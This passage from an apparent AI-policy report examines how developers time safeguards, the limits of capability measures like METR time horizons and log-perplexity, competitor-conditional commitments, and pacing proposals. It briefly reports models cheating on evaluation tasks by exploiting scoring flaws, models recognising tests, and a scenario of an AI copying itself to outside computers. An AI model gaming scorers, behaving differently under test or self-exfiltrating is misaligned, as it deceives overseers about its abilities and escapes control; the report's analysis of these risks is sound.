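A developer can compare the range of dates when it might reach the next tier with the time it needs to prepare the safeguard. Suppose a company estimates in January 2027 that it has a 10% chance of reaching the next tier by June 2027 and a 50% chance by March 2028. If the safeguard takes 14 months and the company starts immediately, it will finish in March 2028 and have a 50% chance of being late. To keep that chance to 10%, it would have had to start in April 2026. The Code requires the estimate and a description of the safeguards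 for each tier, but it doesn't specifically require this comparison. It also doesn't generally require companies to publish their estimates, so outsiders may never see whether a company has made the comparison.

### Whether any framework uses several trajectories

None of the published thresholds comes with a calculation showing how it would perform if progress stalled, stayed steady or accelerated. Google's alerts take into account that a model could reach a critical level before the next assessment, but the published definition doesn't vary the warning distance with the pace of progress. OpenAI's tests for self-improvement can show that progress has become very fast, but they don't provide a trigger for starting earlier, in case that happens, on safeguards that take a long time to put in place.

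Anthropic comes closest, because its AI-research threshold distinguishes steady progress from acceleration, its Roadmap gives dates for safeguards, and some of its promises apply only in named scenarios. But those scenarios concern competitors, and the Roadmap goal for finding weaknesses in the company's filters had the same target date however fast AI research progressed. Anthropic could have added a second date for when it would need the result if AI research accelerated. To set that date in February 2026, it would have had to estimate how soon it might reach its own threshold, with a range wide enough to include November.

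## Whether the warning signs can be measured in time

A trigger works only if someone can measure its signpost before the model reaches the danger level. Developers can currently use time horizons, tests for dangerous abilities, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and log-perplexity, a training statistic that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed as a shared yardstick in November 2026. None of these measures is both precise and clearly tied to a particular danger.

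### Time horizons near the limit of the test

METR measures a time horizon by giving a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimating how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve relating a task's length to the model's chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR needs many tasks that the model fails in order to place that point accurately, but the best models now fail few of METR's tasks.

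The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. With so few long tasks, small changes to the test affect the results. Switching to the new suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 to 214 minutes (55%). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

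The uncertainty is easier to judge in days, so the next table converts METR's intervals into doublings and then into days on the fast trajectory, where horizons double every 88.6 days. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, a METR researcher, adds that capability levels in this range are very hard to tell apart.

| Model | Interval for the 50% horizon | Width in doublings | Width in days |
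|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.1 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 322 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 239 |

Suppose a developer had adopted the 19-hour trigger from the earlier example and then received the reading for Mythos Preview. It would have had 103 days to spare if the true figure was 8.5 hours, but would already have been 136 days late if it was 55 hours.

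Cheating can widen the range further. A model sometimes gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs with cheating. Counting them as failures gives the lowest figure and counting them as successes gives the highest. Neither is obviously right, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. The illustrative danger level of 160 hours lies between the two higher estimates, so the decision would depend on how METR counted those runs.

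METR also usually needs one to two weeks for a single evaluation, and it skips some models altogether. When METR listed the gaps in its public chart in 2026, they included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A developer can run similar tests itself, but outsiders then have to trust the result.

On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a revised measurement 196 days later, on 20 November. On the fast trajectory, a horizon of 16 hours would have grown to about 74 hours in that time. It would have passed all three triggers in the earlier example (19, 38 and 62 hours) with no reliable public measurement at any of them.

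The revision comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR's longer tasks therefore seem to have extended the usable range.

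The new suite also includes open-ended work, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best where a computer can check the answer automatically, so a time horizon mostly measures the abilities that companies find easiest to train.

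Data from inside OpenAI suggest that AI agents have a much shorter time horizon on real research work than on test suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on real research work, compared with about 40 hours for the best models on METR's new suite. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

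Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. His argument is good for the threat of AI taking over AI research, because that work is messy and hard to score. It is weaker for hacking, which is much closer to METR's checkable tasks because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked and can try again hundreds of times. A developer should therefore use the horizon that fits its threat, and may need a different one for each tripwire.

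### Tests for biological and cyber dangers

A test can directly target a dangerous ability, but the most realistic tests are slow. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory biology tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole series, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. That result is weak evidence about the models of 2026, because even half a year is two doublings on the fast trajectory.

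A trial of this size could also miss a real danger, so a developer would be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no danger." Suppose 7% of novices succeed without AI and AI doubles the figure to 14%. With about 76 people in each group, researchers would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. To find it 80% of the time, they would need about 300 people in each group and enough laboratory space for them all.

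Cyber tests are much quicker because they don't need human participants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into through a long series of steps. These tests are easy to repeat, but their results can be hard to interpret. If a model takes over the whole network in three of ten attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. A model that completes 25 of 30 steps is also hard to classify, because the last five might need only a minor improvement or might be by far the hardest.

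The result also depends on what the simulated network includes. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns attacks on well-protected systems. If nobody in the simulation notices the intrusion and tries to stop it, even ten successes out of ten wouldn't show whether a model had reached that threshold.

Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, so safe behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safe behaviour in use.

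### How much AI speeds up AI research

A company that sets tripwires for the automation of AI research can try to measure that automation directly. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This measure covers the company's actual work, unlike a benchmark score. But the result depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

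If the same model rated both months by the same standard, wrongly crediting Claude with human-led work couldn't explain much of the rise. A rater that made this mistake on 10% of human-led work would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February. A change of rater could distort the comparison more, because a newer model might give Claude more credit for the same work. A company can check for this by having people and both models rate the same sample of old projects.

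Two readings also aren't enough to show when the index will reach a trigger. Sarma and colleagues' example of a trigger was AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's index would reach 50% in February 2027 if it kept rising by about 25 points every six months, but in October 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two readings. A company that updates such an index only twice a year could therefore miss the crossing by several months.

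Other measures of the same speed-up give very different numbers. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Both could be right, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for training runs and other people's decisions. But people also tend to be poor judges of their own productivity.

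METR's estimate varies with the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure could be because it underestimated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

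This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's threshold for pace is a doubling. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

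No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If METR's later estimate of 1.9 and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describe a rough probability distribution, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being above 2. The public wording was therefore defensible as a central estimate, but it obscured how close the estimate was to 2. KSL reports METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

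In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that by November, Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, 118 days after 15 July, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI-research threshold.

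Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that these make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is partly convincing, since a faster rival shortens every lead time. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR gets access only when company policy allows it. A threshold based on internal data can therefore warn the public only while the company chooses to share the measurements.

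### Log-perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to track something more basic. Before a company teaches a model to hold conversations or solve problems, it *pretrains* the model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text and code. *Log-perplexity* measures how well the model predicts material that it hasn't seen before. The company notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

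*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

Lower log-perplexity is better, and perfect prediction would give zero. If a model assigned probabilities of 90%, 50%, 50% and 20% to the correct tokens in a four-token test, its log-perplexity would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 1.61) ÷ 4, or about 0.78.

In a post for OpenAI, Pachocki published the company's values on its main test set. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test set is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. The middle column below converts each value into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

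| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", as yet unknown |

The measure has advantages as a signpost. It doesn't run out of difficult questions the way a benchmark does, and a company can calculate it during pretraining. It also reflects improvements in efficiency, which a count of computing power misses.

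Pachocki acknowledges that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and that companies' values are hard to compare because they use different test sets, training data and *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code, and the logarithms add up to 200 for each. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the code into 250 tokens and the second's cuts it into 200, the first model scores 0.80 per token and the second 1.00.

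Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte. Zvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure for comparing companies. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's because the models use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would still need a common test set.

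Nobody knows the lowest achievable value either, because some of the code is impossible to predict. If the floor is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes only 13%. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so equal steps on the scale may not matter equally.

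The last and most serious weakness of log-perplexity as a tripwire is that it misses improvements companies make after pretraining, including training a model to reason step by step. Zvi notes that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's time horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2. A developer that relied on log-perplexity alone would have missed this roughly 60-fold increase.

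Critics also question the measurement. Zvi mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

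Log-perplexity also doesn't predict which ability comes next. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance that cyber and mathematical abilities would appear at the values where they did, and that he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. The table pairs values with abilities only after the abilities have appeared. With so few pairs, almost any steadily improving number would look related to the same abilities. OpenAI's mathematics results might have come mainly from better training after pretraining.

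A developer can still use log-perplexity to decide when to check for unexpected abilities. For example, it might run its full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever log-perplexity falls by 0.02, and limit internal use until the results are in. But it couldn't use log-perplexity to choose between a biological safeguard and a cyber one. For that, it would still need tests of the abilities themselves, including some it hasn't thought of yet.

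### What to do when the reading is unclear

A developer can decide in advance to treat a model as having any dangerous ability that the developer cannot rule out. For a time horizon, this means comparing the trigger with the top of the interval instead of the central estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a central estimate of about 12 hours and an interval that reached 66 hours, so it would have met a 19-hour trigger under this rule but not under one based on the central estimate.

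Under this rule, a developer with an imprecise test would often start work on safeguards much too early. On the fast trajectory, the gap between the central estimate and the top of the interval was 105 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 218 days for Opus 4.6. The prospect of starting too early gives the developer a reason to improve its test, and that reason would be weaker if it acted on the central estimate instead.

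Under this rule, a developer whose tests are too poor to rule anything out would have to treat harmless models as dangerous. Karnofsky describes easier tests that can rule a danger out, and these solve much of the problem. The rule also suits preparations and temporary holds better than very expensive safeguards, for which a developer might reasonably want stronger evidence.

Using several indicators can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators has a 70% chance of detecting a real danger and a 20% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. If a developer acts only when at least two of them give a warning, the chance of detection rises to about 78% and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10%. Sarma and colleagues think comparing multiple imperfect signals is more important than finding one definitive measure. They also think annual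 assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

| The developer acts when | Chance of detecting a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Its only indicator passes the trigger | 70% | 20% |
| Any one of three passes | 97% | 49% |
| At least two of three pass | 78% | 10% |

Requiring two of the three indicators catches more dangers and causes fewer false alarms than relying on a single indicator. Acting when any one of the three appears catches almost every danger but causes many false alarms, so it suits steps that take little effort, such as extra testing. The developer could then wait for a second indicator before starting more demanding work.

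Real indicators aren't independent. Two coding benchmarks tend to miss the same things, so adding a second gives little extra protection. A time horizon, a success rate on the company's own research tasks and log-perplexity make a better combination because they fail for different reasons. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, log-perplexity hardly moved while time horizons rose steeply. In 2026, OpenAI's internal success rates stayed far below what METR's benchmark results would lead one to expect. A developer needs to decide beforehand how it will handle conflicting results, or its executives can quote whichever number supports a release.

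A developer can treat the loss of a measurement as a trigger. Its policy might require it to start preparing safeguards when its best model exceeds the highest value the test can reliably measure, or when the interval around the estimate becomes wider than two doublings. The developer could also delay wider use of the model if the test has produced no result within a set number of weeks.

METR's warning of 8 May shows how much time this rule could save. Suppose a developer's best model had a horizon of 16 hours that day, and the developer immediately started work on its safeguard, which takes 240 days. The safeguard would be finished on 3 January 2027, when the horizon on the fast trajectory would be about 105 hours, still below the danger level of 160. If the developer had instead waited for the new measurement on 20 November, and that measurement was 40 hours, the model would have reached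 the danger level 177 days later on the fast trajectory, 63 days before the safeguard was finished.

Under the rule, someone has to decide when a test has stopped working. AI benchmarks often stop working within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A company about to release a model has a reason to keep using an old test longer. An outside evaluator such as METR is better placed to decide, but it needs to see results from unreleased models to do so in time.

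## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that expects its rivals to carry on may not stop at a danger threshold, even a well-measured one. Suppose two companies, North and South, have each trained a model that crosses such a threshold, and each needs six months to finish its safeguards. Each can stop until its safeguards are ready or continue without them. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100, with North's score first.

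| | South stops | South continues |
|---|---|---|
| **North stops** | 80, 80 | 10, 60 |
| **North continues** | 60, 10 | 40, 40 |

North prefers to stop if South stops (a payoff of 80 against 60) and to continue if South continues (40 against 10). South has the same preferences, so they could end up stopping together or continuing together. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* because each player mainly needs assurance that the other will stop too.

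If *p* is the chance that South stops, North scores an average of 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*) by stopping and 60*p* + 40(1 − *p*) by continuing, so it should stop if *p* is above 60%. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If North has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of stopping, and one holdout is enough to make stopping fail, the chance that they all stop is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

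North can improve these odds by publishing what it will do in each situation. It might promise to stop if South stops, to keep training but restrict access if South continues, and to stop for up to nine months if South is a year behind. South then knows it won't be the only one to stop, provided it can check what North is doing.

Such promises are weaker if continuing alone is very profitable. If continuing alone scored 95, each company would prefer to continue whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to match the other would then need a penalty of more than 15 points to hold. It's hard to know whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. OpenAI wrote on 30 November 2026 that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, which fits the assurance game, but a company that planned to continue regardless would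 also have a reason to say the same.

### What the clauses commit companies to

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) sets out three competitive scenarios. The first two rows below apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The last row covers the case the three scenarios leave out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
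|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
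| Close competitors have weak or unknown safeguards | No specific commitment |

In the last situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". The company is probably in that situation now. It announced in November that it had met the AI-research threshold, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same article counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor is close, and it would need unusually good access to its competitors to show that they are all safe.

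The lead also limits how long the first commitment can last. If Anthropic were 180 days ahead and needed 240 days to build a safeguard, its lead would run out 60 days before the safeguard was ready, and the clause would let it resume. It could resume even earlier, because the commitment ends when the lead is no longer "significant", a word the policy doesn't define.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

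The reasoning is sound when the two models are equally capable. If an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's filters prevent very little. But the argument fails if OpenAI's model is better, because the attacker then gains something by getting past the filters. "More protective than the rival" is also a low standard when the rival has almost no protection.

Google's 2025 framework has a vaguer equivalent. Google wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not set out scenarios or say what it would do in each.

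### Whether a conditional promise binds anyone

Anthropic's old policy was also conditional, though few readers noticed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how a footnote they call an "escape clause" changed. In 2023 the footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in 2024, widened the footnote to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

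Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under its 2026 policy, it starts with weaker protections and adds stronger ones if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

This matters most when the evidence about rivals is poor. Suppose there is a 15% chance of clear evidence that rivals are careful, a 15% chance of clear evidence that they aren't, and a 70% chance that the evidence is unclear. Leaving aside the lead, the old rule keeps the stronger protections in 85% of cases, while the new rule requires them in only 15%. Developers keep most of their safety work private, so the unclear case is likely to be common.

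Williams and Freund, who work at the AI governance research group GovAI, at first reacted negatively to the change. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report admitting high risk while defending a release would attract much less attention. They worried that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy would now weaken their own without adding anything in return.

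They became more positive after studying the details. They think Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and that an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because the admission could delay it by months. The November announcement somewhat supports this last argument, though nobody can know whether Anthropic would have made it under the old policy.

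Their case is weaker on whether Anthropic could have promised more on its own. They suggest a minimum budget for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a set capability level. Neither would require Anthropic to stop while others continued, so the fear of falling behind is a poor reason to leave them out.

Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped alone, careless companies would set the pace and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The game between North and South supports this reasoning only if the score for stopping alone is as low as 10. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of that score, because it makes its money by continuing.

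Critics reply that a promise triggered by rivals may never apply. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls an earlier Anthropic pledge, made in June 2026 and conditional on every rival doing the same, "a pledge that never has to be kept ...". The objection applies equally to the second situation in Appendix A, which a single careless competitor can rule out. It doesn't apply to the clause about having a lead, which requires no cooperation from rivals, or to the clause about copying a better safeguard, which requires only one careful rival.

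Anthropic could reduce the problem by adding a commitment for when it can't tell how careful its rivals are. For example, it could promise to keep a new model from outside users for 60 days and publish what it knows about those rivals. That would be much less of a sacrifice than stopping alone, and it would make ignorance about rivals a reason for some caution.

### Proposals for a common limit

A limit that applied to every developer would remove the fear of being the only one to stop. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. He warned that some of this coordination would be legally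 difficult without government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The evaluators he proposes would check that companies kept their promises, but this has been harder in practice than it sounded. Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property.

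*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation. Three cover risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow development directly. One would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The other would let the government block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety.

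The essay gives no values for those thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei would leave them to a qualified body such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing agency. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic draft, a confidential October proposal to block models that threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But "threaten" also needs a probability, since a 1-in-10 chance of such damage would justify a very different response from a 1-in-10,000 chance.

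The waiting period is the most precise part of the plan. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much it would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they support each other less than they seem to.

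The delay is short because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it five times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, a company makes as much progress as it would in 240 days without AI. The new model would have needed 48 days for the same work, so the wait delays the company by only 12 days. Ten such generations would add 120 days, compared with 600 if research stopped completely during each wait.

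Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who needs to stop, not just slow down. Lifland is more favourable and welcomes the waiting period, but wants a longer one. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on judging each model's safety.

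The law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". If it meant a 10% improvement over the last model, a company could improve its model by 9% every month and never wait, even though the model would be 2.8 times as capable after a year. Lifland's estimate avoids this loophole by assuming the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Measuring the total improvement since the last wait would close the loophole.

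On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a first limit, based partly on log-perplexity, and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki doesn't give a value for the limit.

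On 30 November, OpenAI adopted this as a company position. It wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. It also wants capability thresholds that developers pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. North has the same problem with South, so OpenAI took a useful first step by publishing its own log-perplexity values. But it gave no value for the first limit, named no one to check compliance, and set no penalty for crossing the limit.

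The missing number may make it harder for developers to cooperate. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players contribute to a shared effort to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. Developers don't know where the danger begins either. They still wouldn't know if they agreed on a number, but each company would at least know when the others had promised to stop.

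### Exchanging plans in advance

Under Mengesha's own proposal, a public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file their planned response. Each organisation would state what triggers action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Companies wouldn't have to agree on a threshold. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

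Suppose two developers, North and South, are planning for an AI system that copies itself to outside computers. North plans to stop training once South stops, and South plans to stop once North does. Each plan looks cooperative by itself, but together they mean that neither company stops first. A cloud provider's plan also fails if it assumes that both developers will have stopped within a day. The authority could find the problem by reading the plans and ask North to stop for the first 72 hours whatever South does.

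Mengesha also proposes bonds that an organisation would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger, but doesn't set an amount. If North could earn an extra $500 million by continuing, and the authority had a 50% chance of catching it, the bond would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. Mengesha recognises that companies may refuse to join because a vague plan leaves managers more freedom and a stronger bargaining position with regulators and competitors.

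The registry therefore seems most useful for discovering conflicts, which requires only disclosure. If companies would accept a registry without bonds but not one with them, starting without bonds would be better than waiting.

| Approach | Level that triggers action | Who checks | Penalty | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Appendix A | AI-research threshold, but no figure for a significant lead | Anthropic, with limited outside review | None specified | Count as competitors but aren't bound |
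| Amodei's Part 2 | No capability values | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Government can block a model | Chip export controls |
| OpenAI's common limits | No value | Nobody named | None specified | Should join, but no mechanism |
| Mengesha's registry | Each organisation chooses its own | Public authority and expert panel | Lost bond, amount open | No arrangement specified |

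### Slowing down before the threshold

All four approaches assume that a company can still stop when it reaches the limit. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks it may be too late to stop by then. In lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself, he argued that developers should probably slow down now so that they have the security and risk management they need to stop later.

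Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's argument that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it and carry on. Christiano also argues that the company's risk assessments might fail to show that anything was wrong. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's recommendation as a pause in algorithmic progress until companies have secured their model weights and research secrets.

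If the ability to stop safely counts as a safeguard with its own lead time, the trigger rule applies to it too. If that ability depends on a two-year security upgrade, time horizons on the fast trajectory would double 8.2 times before the upgrade was finished. With the illustrative danger level of 160 hours, the company would have to start the upgrade when time horizons reached about 32 minutes. The best models passed 32 minutes by early 2025, so a company that hasn't started is already late if progress is fast, and slowing development is one of the few ways left to recover the time.

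The rule justifies starting the security work immediately much more clearly than it justifies pausing everything else. If progress is about to stall, a pause sacrifices a great deal and prevents little. Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. If he is roughly right, the losses from an unnecessary pause are a weak objection. But he says such probabilities are subjective and not based on a model or comparable past cases.

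His condition for ending the pause also needs a definition. Security against ordinary criminals might take months to achieve, whereas security against the most capable states is, in RAND's view, still out of reach. A pause that lasted until companies could keep out those states would have no foreseeable end, so before pausing, a developer would need to decide which attackers it must be able to keep out.

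### The case against slowing down

Some opponents reject common limits altogether. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, Freedom Bunker reports. He adds that established companies with many lawyers would shape the rules and keep competitors out. This concern is serious for a law that Anthropic helps to write, and vague thresholds would give officials even more discretion. Amodei's plan partly addresses it by exempting smaller companies and requiring a defined process for blocking a model, but a newcomer would still face the rules once it reached the frontier.

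President Trump objects to stricter rules mainly because of China. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he has cited the risk of China catching up. Amodei responds that the United States should protect its lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

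A 60-day waiting period would fit within that lead. If it delayed American companies by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock estimate, a six-month lead would shrink to about two months, assuming Chinese developers kept their pace and stole nothing. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up even a twelve-month lead. Lifland, who thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, concludes that a long enough slowdown probably needs an agreement with China. He proposes that American companies pause while the US government tries to negotiate one and, if the talks fail, resume as slowly as the competition allows.

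## What has actually triggered developers' decisions

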